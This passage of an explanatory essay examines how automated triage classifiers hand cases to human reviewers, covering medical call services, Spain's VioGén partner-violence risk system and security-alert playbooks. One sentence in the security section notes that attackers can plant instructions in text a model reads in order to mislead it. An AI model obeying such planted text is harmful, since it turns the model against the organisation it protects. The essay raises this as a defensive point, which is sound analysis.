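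In emergencies, confident errors are the most dangerous kind. The psychiatric chatbots missed 23 emergencies, all with high confidence. A service can catch such errors only with triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence. One such trigger is a rule that sends every caller with fever and a stiff neck to a nurse. Another is a call back after twenty minutes, although that will be too late for some patients.

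### Training the classifier around its reviewers

Chow's rule uses one fixed penalty for review, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. In *learning to defer*, designers train the classifier on past cases and the reviewers' decisions, so that it learns when to hand over a case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes an early version. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if all mistakes are equally bad and review carries no penalty, the best policy is to hand over a case when the classifier's chance of being right is no higher than the reviewer's.

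A classifier should hand a case to a nurse when the nurse is more likely to classify it correctly. If the classifier is 90% sure, it should hand over the case if nurses are right on 95% of similar cases, but if it is 60% sure, it should keep the case if nurses are right on only half of them.

The classifier can also specialise. Take an invented service with 300 calls about falls and 700 about chest pain. Nurses are right on 95% of the falls. An ordinary classifier is right on 80% of both, and a specialised one does better on chest pain at the expense of falls:

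| | Falls right | Chest pain right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier alone | 80% | 80% | 800 |
| Specialised classifier alone | 50% | 90% | 780 |
| Ordinary classifier, nurses take falls | 95% | 80% | 845 |
| Specialised classifier, nurses take falls | 95% | 90% | 915 |

The specialised classifier is much better than the ordinary one when it works with the nurses, but worse on its own. The service therefore needs a fallback for nights when no nurse is available.

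Learning to defer can catch some confident errors. If nurses did better than the classifier on low falls in past records, the system can learn to hand those cases to nurses even when the classifier is confident. It can't catch a new kind of error, or one that the nurses also make. It also learns from the nurses who worked there when the data were collected, and they may have left since.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) adds unequal error costs and a limit on each reviewer's workload. Its method needs only one reviewer's judgement per training case. In fraud detection, with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This is encouraging, but it is not evidence about emergency calls, where reviewers are real people and a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one.

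### When reviewers can take one case in ten

Franc and colleagues prove that a limit on the number of reviews leads to the same kind of rule. The service ranks cases by the expected cost of acting on the best label and reviews from the top until the reviewers' time runs out. Here are 1,000 invented calls, again with a cost of 20 for a miss and 1 for a needless urgent response:

| Chance of an emergency | Calls | Cheapest label | Expected cost per call |
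|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 760 | Non-urgent | 0.20 |
| 5% | 50 | Urgent | 0.95 |
| 10% | 100 | Urgent | 0.90 |
| 50% | 60 | Urgent | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30 | Urgent | 0.10 |

If reviewers can take 100 calls, they should take all 50 in the second row and 50 from the third. If their reviews were perfect and instant, this would save 92.5 of the total 322.5 units. Starting instead with the calls at 50%, where the classifier was least sure, would save only 66.

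Real reviews aren't instant. Suppose 60 calls arrive at random each hour, and one nurse needs an average of 8 minutes per review. The formula for the radiologist's queue gives these waits:

| Calls sent to review | Nurse's time in use | Average wait for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5 minutes |
| 8% | 64% | 14 minutes |
| 10% | 80% | 32 minutes |
| 12% | 96% | Over 3 hours |

A manager who slightly lowers the threshold for review as a precaution could move the service from the third row to the fourth. The extra caution would then harm people in the queue who have emergencies. The nurse should therefore take the calls most likely to be emergencies first, rather than the oldest calls. The threshold should also depend on the queue. As the wait grows, sending a case to review risks more harm, so more of the doubtful cases should get the urgent response at once.

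Upgrading patients on reassessment can overload a queue in a similar way. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulated an Indian outpatient department with 368 synthetic patients and six doctors. In one version, simple rules sorted patients once, at registration. In another, an AI system also used their medical histories and reassessed the queue every five minutes. With the AI system, the high-urgency group grew from 36 patients to about 178, and its average wait rose from 1.1 minutes to 52.2. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes instead of 0.9. The upgrades may have been right, since the simulation made some patients deteriorate, but the doctors still saw only about 40 patients an hour.

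### While the case waits

A case under review needs a provisional response. The safest is usually the more urgent of the responses being considered, so that a slow review can't delay help. The reviewer must be able to cancel that response. Dispatch rules usually let staff raise a response but not lower it on their own judgement. Under such a rule, the urgent response would stand even if the reviewer found it unnecessary, and escalating the case would lead to over-triage.

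The alternative is to ask another question. Suppose 100 callers each have a 10% chance of an emergency. Sending all of them an urgent response gives a loss of 90 units. Now suppose nine of the ten people with emergencies would answer yes to a further question, and so would 18 of the other 90. If the service sends the urgent response only to those who say yes, it makes 18 needless responses and misses one emergency. The loss is then 18 + 20 = 38 units, less than half as much, and the question may take only a few seconds.

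This works only if the answer changes the label when it should. Srirag and colleagues' models mostly fixed on the opening complaint. Removing later parts of the conversation hardly changed their accuracy, and in the four models that allowed the measurement, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on. When the models could choose when to commit to a level, most did so in the first half of the conversation. Three clinicians tended to wait longer and came much closer to the correct levels, with weighted kappas of 0.89 to 0.94 against 0.30 for the best model. (Those clinicians' kappas are higher than nurses usually achieve, so the written conversations may have been clearer than real ones.)

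Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, directly tested the choice between asking questions and referring the patient. They revealed each of 50 synthetic cases in four stages, for a total of 200 situations. At each stage, three models could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or hand over to a clinician. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases even after it had received the full record.

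Yang and Wu then compared the question Qwen chose with a random one. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% after a random one, but its diagnoses were no more accurate (65% were right after its own question and 67% after a random one). A well-chosen question seems to have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis without improving its accuracy, though even the difference in how often it gave one could be chance.

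They also compared the three options with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. Qwen made 32 wrong diagnoses under the simpler choice. With three options it avoided 14 of these, but the published totals imply that 13 became referrals and only one became a correct diagnosis. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. The cases concern diagnosis, not urgency, but they are a good reason to test the questions and the referrals separately. A live service should also limit the number of questions and start the urgent response if time runs out.

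### Seventeen alarms and two physicians

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge whether an escalation was right. The study evaluated an AI agent that reads blood pressure, oxygen and weight measurements from patients' homes. The agent looks up each patient's history and then chooses one of four levels, from "emergency", which requires contact within an hour, to "not an issue". AnsibleHealth, the company that developed the agent, ran the study.

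Six clinicians, all co-authors, graded 500 readings without seeing the agent's labels. Three of them graded each reading, and at least two of the three agreed on 467 readings. The agent matched the majority on 324 of these, chose a more urgent level on 105 and a less urgent one on 38.

Two physicians then re-graded the 17 readings on which the agent had been at least two levels more urgent than the majority. Kim and colleagues report that they validated the agent's escalation in 88% and 94% of cases. These figures combine two different verdicts:

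| The physician's new level | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
| As urgent as the agent's, or more | 7 (41%) | 11 (65%) |
| Between the majority's and the agent's | 8 (47%) | 5 (29%) |
| The same as the majority's | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) |

In the middle row, the physician thought both the majority and the agent were wrong, so a fairer summary is that physicians fully supported the agent in 41% and 65% of cases.

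The result still casts doubt on the majority's labels. The majority had called nine of the 17 readings "not an issue", but neither physician did for any of them. One was the weight of an 87-year-old woman who had left hospital the day before and gained more than 5 kg in about two days, a sign of fluid retention. The agent called it urgent, one physician agreed, and the other called it an emergency. The original graders had typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading, and any two of them agreed on only 60% of readings.

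### Should the reviewer see the AI's label?

The two physicians saw the agent's full reasoning and the original graders' labels before choosing a level. The reasoning may have helped them notice a weight gain they would otherwise have missed. It may also have led them to choose a level they wouldn't have chosen on their own, a risk known as automation bias. The study can't separate these two effects. *ConfTriage* (2026), which describes a system that refers doubtful lung scans from a language model to a specialist model, warns that language models' answers can be persuasive even when wrong.

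A *blinded* second review hides the label from the reviewer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' clinician read the patient's message and the model's free-text advice, but not the reference label or the labels two AI judges had assigned. In one case the model and both judges chose home monitoring, which matched the reference. The clinician thought it was too early to choose any level, because the illness needed time to become apparent. A reviewer who had seen three matching labels might not have raised that objection. The blinding was only partial, because the clinician could still see the model's advice.

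For live cases, a sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the facts that the AI collected, such as the two weights and the date of discharge, but hold back its label and argument. The reviewer records a level, then sees the AI's and may change the first answer. This takes slightly longer, but it keeps the first judgement independent and still gives the reviewer a chance to notice something they missed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns which information to give each reviewer as well as which reviewer to choose.

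A physician who knows that only flagged cases are sent for review can guess the AI's label even when it is hidden. Mixing in some cases that the AI classified as routine removes that clue.

### The cases nobody reviews

It also provides information that the escalated cases can't. In the example of 1,000 calls, the reviewers see 100, all of which would otherwise have been labelled urgent. They find about 92 false alarms and no missed emergencies, so they could reasonably report that the classifier is too cautious. But between seven and eight emergencies are among the 760 calls labelled non-urgent, which no reviewer sees. If the service then makes the classifier less cautious, it will miss more emergencies.

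Because the decision to check a case depends on its label, the checked cases give a distorted picture of the errors, a problem called *verification bias*. A random audit of the low-urgency labels corrects this distortion.

Kim and colleagues' re-grading has the same gap. The physicians checked 17 of the 105 readings that the agent rated more urgent than the majority did, all of them at least two levels higher. They checked none of the 38 that the agent rated less urgent and none of the 324 on which the two agreed. Re-grading could therefore show that an apparent false alarm was a correct label, but it could reveal a new miss only among those 17 readings. The physicians raised the majority's level in at least 15 of the 17, so they might have raised some of the others too. If they had raised 5% of the 324 agreed readings, the number the agent under-triaged would have risen from 38 to 54.

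## Fixed responses outside medicine: police protection and computer security

Police forces and computer security teams also use categories to select responses that somebody wrote in advance. Far fewer people have studied their errors, so it is tempting to borrow the medical findings. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The true category becomes known later, so a service can count its errors.
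2. Nobody is trying to fool the classifier, so new cases will resemble the test cases.
3. Different raters err independently, so a second opinion catches many mistakes.
4. Someone sees the case again soon, so a wrong label does limited harm.

Medicine meets these four conditions only in part. Two copies of a language model don't err independently, and a caller who gets phone advice may never see a nurse. Still, all four come fairly close to being met for a patient in a hospital waiting room, but not for a woman who reports her husband to the Spanish police or a company with an intruder in its network.

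### How VioGén attaches protection to a score

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked or threatened his partner or former partner will do so again. (Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own systems.) An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and fills in a form with 35 items, such as whether the man used a weapon. Software adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a risk level. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, explains that a second calculation checks for signs that an attack could be lethal and, if it finds them, raises the level by one.

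The system used to have five risk levels: negligible (officially "not appreciated"), low, medium, high and extreme. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025, removed the negligible level and states that the system doesn't use machine learning. Police must apply the measures for each level, and each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. The case counts here come from Elia (2026), *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*.

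| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2026 | Main police measures | Routine reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days with court measures in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional patrols near her home, work and children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent random checks on the man, a request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
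| Extreme | 20 | A permanent guard for her, intensive monitoring of him | 72 hours |

Like ambulance dispatchers, officers may raise the level but not lower it. They accept the software's level about 95% of the time, a figure that comes from a 2014 study. Critics attribute this to automation bias, but officers would also keep the level if they agreed with it, and they must keep it if they think it is too high. A better test would be whether women whose level officers raised were attacked more often than similar women whose level officers kept.

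The cut-offs between levels are a more serious problem. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) lists three criteria the designers used to set them in an earlier version of the form. Few dangerous cases should fall below the first cut-off, most grave cases should be rated above medium, and the number of women at each level should be in proportion to the resources for protecting them. The third criterion makes the label depend partly on police capacity, much as a triage level depends on hospital capacity when nurses assign it by how many beds are free. A judge who reads "low" can't tell how much the rating reflects the danger and how much a shortage of officers.

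### Renewed violence after a low score

According to a 2024 New York Times investigation that The Star reprinted, 8% of women scored negligible and 14% of those scored low reported that they had been harmed again. The two levels are at least in the right order. But one woman in seven is a lot for a group that gets mainly advice and phone calls. By the threshold formula, a service that withholds patrols at a 14% risk is treating a missed attack as at most about six times as bad as unnecessary patrols. (If patrols would have prevented only half of the attacks, the figure is about 12.)

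The true rates are probably higher, because many women don't report violence. Eticas cites a national survey in which only 21.7% of women who had suffered violence from a partner had reported him.

At the higher levels, protection hides the scale's errors because police who guard a woman never learn whether the man would have attacked her otherwise. Suppose that 40% of women at the high level would be attacked without protection, and that protection prevents three-quarters of those attacks. Only 10% are then attacked, fewer than the 14% at the low level, so the scale appears to have ranked the women in the wrong order even though it ranked them correctly. Doctors seldom have this problem to the same degree, since a scan can show a torn aorta whether or not surgeons later repair it.

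An individual woman's true category therefore stays unknown, and for groups it becomes known only in part. The police manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), describes an assessment as an estimate of probability, not a prediction of the future.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that a 2017 study by the ministry's team, which designed the system, found an area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a woman who suffers a new assault had a higher score than one who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5. The effect of protection complicates this measure too.

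### Fifty-five of 98 killings

The New York Times also examined judicial reviews of 98 killings, published between 2010 and 2022. VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. This is a share of the women killed, not of the women scored low, although it is often taken as the system's error rate. The chance that a low-scored woman will be killed depends on how many women have low scores, nearly all of whom survive.

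How many of the 98 women we should expect at the lowest levels also depends on how many cases each level holds. In Eticas's yearly figures for 2015 to 2021, the two lowest levels held 94% of active cases in the first year and 87% in the last. If VioGén had assigned levels at random, we would expect between 85 and 92 of the 98 women to be at those levels. The actual number was 55, which implies that men killed women rated at medium risk or above at roughly 5 to 13 times the rate of the others, despite the extra protection.

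An older figure, from a leaked 2014 judicial document described by AlgorithmWatch, looks worse. Of 15 women killed after reporting their attacker, 14 (93%) had a low or non-specific risk level. Assigning risk levels at random would produce about the same share, although 15 women are too few to establish much.

These estimates are rough because they use the number of active cases on one day rather than the number of assessments. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a police chief in Malaga says VioGén rates nine or ten women there as extreme every month. Yet Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) shows nobody at that level in the whole province on 31 October 2025. Women presumably stay at the extreme level only briefly, so a one-day count misses most of them.

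Still, over half of the women killed in the sample were among those who got the least protection. A small risk spread over many women can cause more deaths than a large risk to a few, so better protection for the women rated at highest risk can't prevent most of the killings.

### The ministry's defence and the outside audit

The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It adds that men have killed only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system, too few to predict accurately. The point about rarity is strong. By 23 November 2026, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year, 13 of whom had reported them. VioGén's check for lethal violence had marked 14,037 cases. Even if these included all 13 women, that would be about one killing per 1,080 marked cases.

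The ministry also points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may well have contributed, but laws, courts and women's willingness to report all changed over the same period. If more women now report early or milder violence, the percentage would fall even if the software had no effect.

It would be unethical to leave a random group of women unprotected to measure the effect of protection, but the ministry could compare women whose totals fell just below the cut-off for medium risk with those just above it. The two groups should be almost equally at risk and differ mainly in the protection they got. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't have the data.

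Eticas, which studies the social effects of algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018. The ministry didn't take up the offer, so Eticas audited the system from outside and interviewed 31 women who had been through it. Over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while in shock, and others found the questions ambiguous. About a third never learned their risk level. These women came from a survivors' network, so the percentages may not apply to all women VioGén assesses, but they give good reason to doubt the quality of the answers it uses.

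Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to the data. This does limit what the audit can conclude, but the ministry withheld the data. The dispute over access continues. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council has given the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical incidents.

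### Fear, judges and the next assessment

A woman reporting her husband may have several reasons to withhold information, whereas a patient may forget a symptom but usually has no reason to hide it. Luz, one of the women in the New York Times investigation, repeatedly got a low risk score because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme. AlgorithmWatch describes a woman whose husband killed her the day after she reported him. She had been so frightened that she could report only that he had stolen her car keys.

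A man can influence the answers without knowing the 35 items, by frightening the woman giving them. VioGén may therefore have the least information about the most dangerous men, and extra test cases won't correct that. The ministry tells officers to check what they hear against witnesses and other sources, which should help. VioGén scored Lobna Hemid as low risk in January 2022, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them.

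Judges could provide a second opinion. They receive VioGén's report automatically, but Morondo Taramundi explains that they don't have to follow it and can ask for a forensic assessment. A judge in Malaga told the BBC that the score is one of several things she considers, and that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women at the lowest risk levels.

Other judges have relied on it more heavily. In 2016, one refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. A judge who relies on the score can't catch its mistakes. Its designers also meant it for allocating police time, while the court has to decide whether to keep a man away from a woman. Judges could form a first view from the facts and see the score afterwards,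 as in a blinded second review.

VioGén also has a form of escalation. When the second calculation finds signs of lethal violence, the report recommends that the court get an expert assessment. The assessment could add new information, but both calculations use the same form, so a woman who is afraid to answer its questions is likely to go without this safeguard as well.

A woman may also wait weeks to be reassessed. In January 2025, a woman called Lina was rated at medium risk, which meant a follow-up within 30 days. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner. Under the 2025 rules, a woman at medium risk or above must have her first reassessment within 15 days. The same limit applies to a woman at low risk who gets court protection, as Hemid did. This is an improvement, but 15 days is still far longer than patients in a waiting room would go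 between assessments.

The removal of the negligible level is harder to judge. The ministry says the old name didn't fit the serious attacks that sometimes followed, and judges can no longer cite a "negligible" score. But the change merged two groups with different rates of renewed harm. The low level now covers 84% of active cases, so it does little to help an officer with a hundred active cases decide whom to call first.

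Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry is preparing another revision, with new risk factors, after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce it. A factor that is common among the victims is useful only if it is less common among other women in the system, so the numbers at each level matter here too.

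Much of the medical advice about procedure still applies to VioGén. The police should not let staffing influence the label, should record the original level beside any override, and should get second opinions from people with new information. They could also adapt the random audit by having a specialist interview a sample of low-scored women again without seeing the first form. This would measure how often the form missed something important, but not how many of the women were in danger. The medical methods for counting under-triage and proving a limit on it don't work well here because they need a reference standard, which police protection and women's silence both distort.

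### Alerts that select a playbook

In computer security, software monitors a company's laptops, servers and logins and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A classifier then puts the alert into a category, such as a stolen password or ransomware (software that encrypts files and demands payment). The category selects a *playbook*, the security term for a protocol. The playbook for a stolen password might lock the account, and the one for ransomware might isolate the machine from the rest of the network while the security team investigates.

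The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which replaced a 2012 edition. It recommends that organisations check each report, categorise and prioritise the incident, escalate it if necessary and contain the damage. Most of these steps resemble those in ambulance dispatch. The guide doesn't set a maximum rate of misclassification.

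AI can already remove much of the work of sorting alerts. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, trained a model on analysts' past decisions and used it in a working security centre. Over six months, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a low false negative rate of 1.36%. But a model trained on analysts' decisions can also learn their mistakes, and comparing its output with those decisions wouldn't reveal them.

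Analysts seem more cautious with language models. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with interpreting technical data and with writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves.

### Why reversible steps come first

Real attacks are rare among alerts, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. A hypothetical company gets 100,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are real attacks. Its classifier catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 alerts, so only about 9% of the alerts it flags are real attacks.

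Suppose that missing an attack does 500 units of harm, isolating a healthy machine does 1, and wiping one does 100. The threshold formula then justifies isolation when the chance of an attack exceeds 0.2%, and wiping when it exceeds 17%. The company should therefore isolate every flagged machine automatically, but wipe one only after someone has investigated. Isolation also gives the investigator time, like sending an ambulance while a nurse is still asking questions.

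A reversible step can still do serious harm. Isolating a laptop may interrupt one person's work for an hour, but isolating a hospital's prescription server could delay treatment for every patient. A playbook's response therefore needs to depend on the machine as well as the type of attack. Some effects also remain after the step is reversed. Isolating a machine alerts the intruder, who may then hide elsewhere or start destroying files. NIST's wider cybersecurity framework, on which the guide builds, mentions the choice between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer.

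### When an attacker chooses the cases

An attacker can try to get an attack classified as ordinary work, for example by using a stolen password during office hours, or to get harmless activity classified as an attack. Enough false alarms can hide a real one, and sometimes the playbook's response itself does the damage. If a company locks an account after several wrong passwords, an outsider can lock an employee out just by typing wrong passwords. When a classifier reads text, the attacker may have written some of it and can include instructions meant to mislead the model.

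The methods for proving an error limit fail here because they assume that new cases resemble the test cases, and an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a classifier with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then repeat the attack that worked. The miss rate for that attack may be close to 100%, while the measured average miss rate hardly changes.

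Errors are also rarely independent, because many companies buy the same security products, which attackers can buy and practise on too. Shared products can spread mistakes even without an attacker. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a vital Windows file for a virus and quarantined it, disabling large numbers of computers around the world. The mistake affected every customer who had the update and the wrong version of Windows, whereas a nurse's mistake affects one patient at a time. Companies can limit such damage by trying an update on a few machines first and by capping how many machines a playbook may isolate in an hour without a person's approval.

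How soon someone sees the case again depends on the first label. Sensors keep recording, so an intruder the classifier misses may set off another alert within seconds. If the classifier had a 1.36% chance of missing the attack at each alert, and the two misses were independent, it would miss both in only about one attack in 5,400. But if the attacker has found a disguise that works, the second alert gets the same wrong label as the first, and an intruder who disables the sensor won't cause a second alert.

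A company can test its security classifier by paying a team to attack its network. It knows the true category of these cases in advance, so it can count how many the classifier catches. Hospitals and VioGén lack this advantage because nobody can ethically cause real strokes or partner violence as a test. Staged attacks cover only the methods the team thinks of, so they can reveal weaknesses but can't prove a limit on what a real attacker will get through. The medical lesson that carries over best is therefore to limit what a wrong label can do. A cap on automatic isolation or a ban on automatic wiping works even when the attack is new.
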